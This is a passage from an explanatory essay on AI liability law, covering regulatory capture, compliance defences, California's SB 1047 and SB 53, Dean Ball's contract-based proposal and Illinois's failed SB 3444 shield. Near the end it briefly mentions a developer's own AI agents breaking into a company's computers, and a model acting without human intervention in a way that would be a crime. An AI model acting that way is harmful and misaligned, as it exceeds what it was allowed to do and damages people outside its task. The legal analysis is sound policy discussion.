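Developers may also gain too much influence over the agency, a problem known as *regulatory capture*. An agency that needs experts would probably have to hire them from the industry or rely on the industry's advice. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are harder to capture, but not immune. Companies and industry groups have long lobbied legislatures for changes in tort law that would protect them.

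Rules may also be too weak. A legislature worried about losing AI companies to another state might require a safety report but give nobody the power to act on it. Such a law could make the public feel safer without changing much about the models.

Schwarcz and Wolff strongly doubt that insurers could manage AI risks, but they accept that regulators face many of the same difficulties in deciding which safeguards to require. They therefore put more emphasis on collecting information about incidents and safeguards. They point to cybersecurity, where American officials waited for insurers to gather data on attacks. They argue that mandatory reporting could have started 20 years earlier and that, if it had, everyone would now know much more about which defences work.

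The strongest case for regulation under present uncertainty is for reporting rules, which can be useful even if the agency doesn't know how to make a model safe. The information may also help courts and insurers. But reports prevent harm only if somebody uses them, and the first report of a catastrophic failure might come after the catastrophe.

### Should compliance protect a developer?

Developers often argue that a company that follows the rules shouldn't also face lawsuits. American courts don't usually accept compliance as a complete defence, but a legislature can make it one.

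In the earlier example with two developers, the government required basic testing and kept liability, and the total cost to society was $155 million. If basic testing gave a developer complete protection from lawsuits, the second developer would have no reason to do thorough testing. The total would rise to $235 million, because the accident risk from the more dangerous model would double. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such protection would also stop safety practices from improving. They criticize unconditional protection even more strongly, comparing it with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

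*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) makes a reasonable argument for giving companies that comply with regulation some protection from liability. Courts make errors, and the risk of an unpredictable judgment can discourage a company from doing something that benefits many people besides its owners. If regulators can judge the danger in advance and set a suitable standard, society may gain by protecting companies that meet it. Depending on the circumstances, the best policy may be to block lawsuits completely or only to reduce the penalty.

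Reducing damages instead of removing them can preserve much of the incentive to do more than the rule requires. Suppose basic testing halved the damages in the example. The second developer would expect to spend $60 million in total on basic testing and damages, compared with $55 million if it did thorough testing. It would therefore still do thorough testing, and society would lose nothing.

Complete protection from liability makes the most sense when regulators understand the danger well, the benefits to outsiders are large, and lawsuits would probably drive the product from the market. Frontier AI may often meet the last two conditions, but it doesn't yet meet the first. If a legislature gives complete protection to any developer that files a safety report, the report will limit the developer's liability far more than it limits the risk.

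### What California chose

California has considered both approaches. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that broke the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both, told NBC News that the first bill had focused more on liability and the second on transparency.

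According to Schwarcz and Wolff, SB 53 caps a company's fine at $1 million, even if an incident causes over 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The cap applies to penalties under the statute, so it doesn't prevent victims from suing for their losses under ordinary tort law.

A $1 million penalty would hardly affect a large developer's safety decisions, because even if the developer were certain to pay it, the penalty alone would give it no reason to spend more than $1 million on complying. SB 53 therefore depends mostly on how others respond once the information is public. Customers, investors and journalists may put pressure on a developer that reports weak safeguards, and a plaintiff might use the report to show that the developer knew about a danger.

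Schwarcz and Wolff think California was wise to choose reporting over liability. Their argument supports adding reporting more than leaving out liability. Required reports can give a court better evidence of what a developer knew, and the prospect of damages gives the developer a reason to act on what it reports.

SB 53 largely leaves companies to describe the risks. A developer that wants to look safe can choose its words carefully, and an outsider who has never seen the model may not notice what is missing. An audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, could reduce this problem by having someone else check the developer's claims. Audits would help most if the auditor could examine the model and the company's records, and if the developer couldn't easily replace an auditor who criticised it.

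## The case for no new liability rules

People who think legislatures should not create new liability for AI hold at least three different positions. Some think existing negligence law is enough. Others would let contracts decide who pays for most AI harms and keep tort law's role small. A third group would shield developers from some lawsuits that people can bring today.

Under existing law, a bystander injured by a careless developer can sue. If contracts replaced tort law, her compensation might depend on terms other people had negotiated. Under a liability shield, she might be unable to sue if the accident had hurt enough other people. So anyone who thinks existing law is enough has good reason to oppose a shield.

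### Existing law

Lior defends existing law by pointing out that when the internet created new kinds of harm, courts adjusted tort law but didn't replace it. Judges and juries already weigh consumers' safety against support for a new industry, and Lior sees no evidence that they won't be able to do the same for AI. A 2024 summary of the argument on Oxford Law Blogs compares AI to the Wizard of Oz, who turns out to be just a man behind the flames and loud noises.

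Developers would still have legal duties if legislatures passed no new liability rules. According to Lawfare, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. A developer that carelessly released a dangerous model could therefore owe damages even if no statute mentioned AI.

Courts can also change existing law without a statute. Lior accepts that they may modify the standard of care for AI. By similar reasoning, a court could decide that training an advanced model is abnormally dangerous, as Weil wants. The claim that existing law can adapt therefore doesn't settle whether developers should be strictly liable.

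The history is most reassuring about accidents that happen often. Courts could work out what to expect of drivers from many crashes, most of them small enough for a driver or an insurer to pay for. They would have few chances to learn from AI catastrophes, and the first one might bankrupt the developer. Relying on existing law alone means assuming that catastrophes are very unlikely, or that courts and developers will learn enough from smaller accidents to prevent them.

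Ramakrishnan does not hold this position, though he prefers negligence to strict liability. The ALI Adviser reports that he wants courts to extend negligence law to some economic and emotional injuries, such as those a model causes by stealing or deceiving. He also thinks tort law has faults that courts cannot fix. Abraham and Sharkey think legislatures would have to write some of the rules for AI harms.

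### Ball's history of tort law

Dean Ball makes the case for contracts in *How Should AI Liability Work?*, a pair of 2025 essays in Hyperdimensional. In June 2026, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that OpenAI had hired him as head of strategic futures.

For most of American history, Ball writes, people used contracts to decide who would pay if something went wrong, and tort law filled the gaps. Mass production made this harder because buyers couldn't negotiate with a large manufacturer. A court could also dismiss a buyer's negligence claim if she had contributed to the accident in any way. In the mid-20th century, a group of judges and scholars led by Roger Traynor, Guido Calabresi and William Prosser expanded negligence law. Courts also began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for their products, even when a contract said otherwise. The reformers hoped that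 companies would compete to make safer products and that insurance would cover the remaining losses.

Ball considers the result a failure. He blames it for lost innovation, for malpractice insurance rates that rose 30% a year in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and for towns cancelling recreation programmes they could no longer insure. He borrows the comparison of tort law to a casino, where a few plaintiffs win large sums and most get nothing. He hears the same arguments from people who now want liability to make AI companies compete on safety.

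Ball's main example is Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose covered him in the weedkiller Roundup. A jury awarded him $289 million, which fell to $21 million after appeals. The manufacturer has paid more than $10 billion over other Roundup claims. Ball finds it strange that juries can reject the judgment of expert regulators, and he writes that the World Health Organization (WHO), among others, considers Roundup unlikely to cause cancer. But the WHO's own cancer research agency classified Roundup's active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Because the experts disagreed, the case is a poor example of a jury overruling them.

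Ball also admits that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved. Without some estimate, his list of costs can't show that the reforms did more harm than good.

According to a more favourable history in Lawfare, product liability grew because new technologies endangered people whom contracts didn't protect, and it can adapt to AI in the same way. In the 19th century, an injured person could usually get nothing from a manufacturer unless she had a contract with it. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) removed this obstacle in a case about a man whose car had a defective wheel. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick.

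### Contracts negotiated by AI

Software companies have mostly avoided this kind of liability, but Ball doubts that this will last. In the second essay on Hyperdimensional, he mentions the hundreds of millions of dollars Apple paid over its battery-management software. He also cites claims against Snap over a feature that displayed users' speed and contributed to car crashes. He calls defending the status quo the riskiest choice for AI companies, because judges could impose strict liability without any legislature voting for it.

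Ball calls the status quo "no liability" in one passage, but later writes that tort law probably already applies to AI. The later statement is more accurate, and it means his proposal to protect companies from tort claims would take away rights that injured people probably have now.

Under the proposal, AI systems acting for a developer and its business customer would quickly negotiate a contract for each use of a model, and other AI systems would estimate the risks. A developer might promise to cover large losses for a florist but accept much less of the risk for a hospital. Lawmakers could set minimum terms and require developers to publish basic information about their models. Developers would be protected from tort claims in return for taking part.

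Such contracts could work well for harm to the customers themselves. Suppose $1 million of testing would prevent $3 million of expected losses to a developer's customers. If the customers understood the risk, they would pay up to $3 million more for a tested model, so the developer would test it.

If the losses instead fell on strangers, neither the developer nor its customers would have a financial reason to pay for the testing. If tort law made either of them compensate the strangers, the testing would again be worth $3 million to them, and they could divide its cost in their contract.

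### People outside the contract

A reader named Cullen pointed out in the comments on Hyperdimensional that a bystander has no contract with the developer, and that the terms she would accept depend on whether she could sue without one. Cullen argued that leaving the loss with her is also a policy choice, and an inefficient one, because the developer can make its product safer much more easily than she can. Another reader added that contracts don't help when a criminal uses a model to hurt a stranger and has no money to compensate the victim.

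Ball replied that contracts can help some outsiders, and his proposal allows for terms that compensate them. He suspects that, apart from catastrophes, the harms contracts can't cover are fairly rare, and he thinks AI safety advocates discuss almost nothing but harm to outsiders. He considers tort liability a burden on businesses everywhere, so he wants the law to keep it "narrowly circumscribed".

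Contracts sometimes protect strangers. For example, a landlord may require a tenant to buy insurance that pays injured visitors, largely because the visitors could sue the landlord. If companies in Ball's system had complete protection from tort claims, lawmakers would have to require the compensation instead, which would in effect be a new liability rule.

Nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders to the contracts Ball proposes. He accepts that the contracts would not suit such cases well, and gives the example of a drug company that accidentally causes a pandemic while doing research with an AI system. For such risks he suggests technical standards, or shared insurance like the nuclear industry's. He also thinks liability alone gives companies little reason to prevent these harms, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

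Ball's contract proposal is meant for ordinary commercial harms. It doesn't assume that catastrophes won't happen, and it leaves open what the law should do about the harms that worry Weil.

### Risks that nobody can measure

Ball has a separate objection to liability for catastrophes. In the same discussion on Hyperdimensional, he complained that the liability debate is "helplessly focused on extreme tail risks that nobody really understands". He wrote that businesses and their insurers need to know who will pay for the risks they face today. He also predicted that lawyers would gradually stretch any law about catastrophes to cover ordinary accidents.

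A risk that nobody can measure can still have a substantial expected cost, so uncertainty alone doesn't show whether a precaution is worth buying. Suppose half of the experts think a model can't cause a certain $50 billion accident, and the other half think there is a 0.1% chance that it will. If neither group is more credible, the chance is 0.05% and the expected harm is $25 million. A $10 million precaution that halves the chance would prevent $12.5 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying even though half the experts consider it useless. If only a tenth of the experts believed in the danger, the precaution would prevent just $2.5 million of expected harm and wouldn't be worth buying.

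Uncertainty is also a weaker objection to compensatory damages than to some other policies. A rule that requires the $10 million precaution costs $10 million even if the danger is imaginary. If developers pay only for harm that happens, a developer that correctly believes its model is safe can skip the precaution and pay no damages.

The sceptical developer might still have to pay for weak lawsuits or for compulsory insurance from a nervous insurer. The objection is also still serious against punitive damages for uninsurable risks, because those damages depend on a jury's estimate of the danger.

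The history Ball tells gives some support to his prediction that lawyers would stretch the law. But liability also contracts, as it did in 1998 when the *Restatement* changed its test for product designs. Ball had to add a mention of that change to his first essay on Hyperdimensional.

### Illinois's proposed shield

The third position would reduce the liability that developers already have. The California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules* reports that Ball considered a federal shield from most liability, as part of a trade, the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to support. In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would shield developers from liability for catastrophes.

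The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. An advanced model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

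A developer would not be liable for a critical harm, even one caused by its negligence, if it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on its safety tests at the time of release. The exemption would not cover harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

The bill set no minimum level of safety. A protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as the developer's tests, safeguards and danger thresholds. The developer had to state in it whether outside experts would assess the risks, but didn't have to use any. The developer could redact trade secrets. It didn't have to meet the publication conditions for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

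The requirement to follow the protocol also seems to have covered only the period before release. If so, a developer that promised to monitor its model afterwards and then stopped might have kept its protection.

### What the shield would have done to incentives

OpenAI made the main argument for the bill in a statement, saying that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (quoted in Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). A defender could add that liability has limited influence over harms too large for a developer to pay for. But the shield would make people safer only if the published protocols prevented more harm than the threat of negligence lawsuits does.

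This is doubtful, because developers would have written their own protocols and nobody would have had to check them. Developers could also have afforded to pay for many of the harms. Damage of $1 billion is about 0.07% of OpenAI's reported $1.4 trillion valuation.

Suppose a developer can take two precautions that cost $5 million each. One removes a 1% chance of a $900 million accident, and the other removes a 0.2% chance of a $10 billion accident in which the model acts on its own. The first prevents $9 million of expected harm and the second $20 million. If a court would consider it negligent to omit either one, existing law gives the developer a reason to take both. Under the shield, unless a court might consider omitting the second reckless, the developer would have a financial reason to take only the first, because it would owe no damages for the larger accident.

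If the $10 billion accident will never happen, as someone who thinks AI catastrophes are fanciful might answer, the developer will never have to pay for it under existing law. The shield would save the developer some insurance and legal costs, and perhaps calm investors, but the developer would not need it to protect useful models from damages awards.

Akey and Appel's study of toxic waste also suggests that weaker liability can make companies less careful. The ruling they studied limited only one source of payment, but SB 3444 would have removed negligence liability for an entire class of disasters.

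The bill would also have protected developers in some of the cases where causation is easiest to prove. The shield could have applied if a developer's own agents broke into a company's computers, as in the Hugging Face case, and did $1 billion of damage. It might not have applied if a human hacker used a model to attack a power company. The developer could have argued that its model aided the hacker's crime without human intervention, and a court would have had to decide whether that was enough for the shield to apply.

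Lior, who defends existing tort law, criticised the bill. She told Munis that a defendant's state of mind doesn't usually matter when its activity is highly dangerous, and that victims would find it very hard to prove intent. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

Supporters of a liability shield could point to Section 230, the law that protects online platforms. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, write that many people credit it with making the modern internet possible. But Schonander and MacCarthy think it also let platforms become sources of disinformation and harm to children, and they want Congress to affirm that AI companies are responsible for their products. Abraham and Sharkey think a similar immunity for every kind of AI would usually be unworkable.

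### How the bill failed

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that the company testified for a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents. According to Munis, that bill would also have made developers liable if their models killed or injured a child or caused severe emotional distress.

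Cutinello reports that at a state Senate hearing on the AI bills, TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to separate state laws in general. TechNet said that smaller companies would struggle to keep up with them and that some companies might stop operating in Illinois.

In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said in written testimony that the company did not support the shield in SB 3444 (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help make safety rules more consistent, and had been "silent" about the shield.

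This explanation fits poorly with the bill's text, which made publishing a safety protocol a condition for receiving the shield. A developer that published nothing would have lost only the protection and would not have broken the law. Without the shield, almost nothing in the bill would have given a company a reason to be more open about safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic both went on to endorse SB 315, a later version of SB 3261. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate repeatedly extended the shield bill's deadline, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. The record lists no floor vote. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

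Proposals in Congress from autumn 2026 would create new liability rules, including Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
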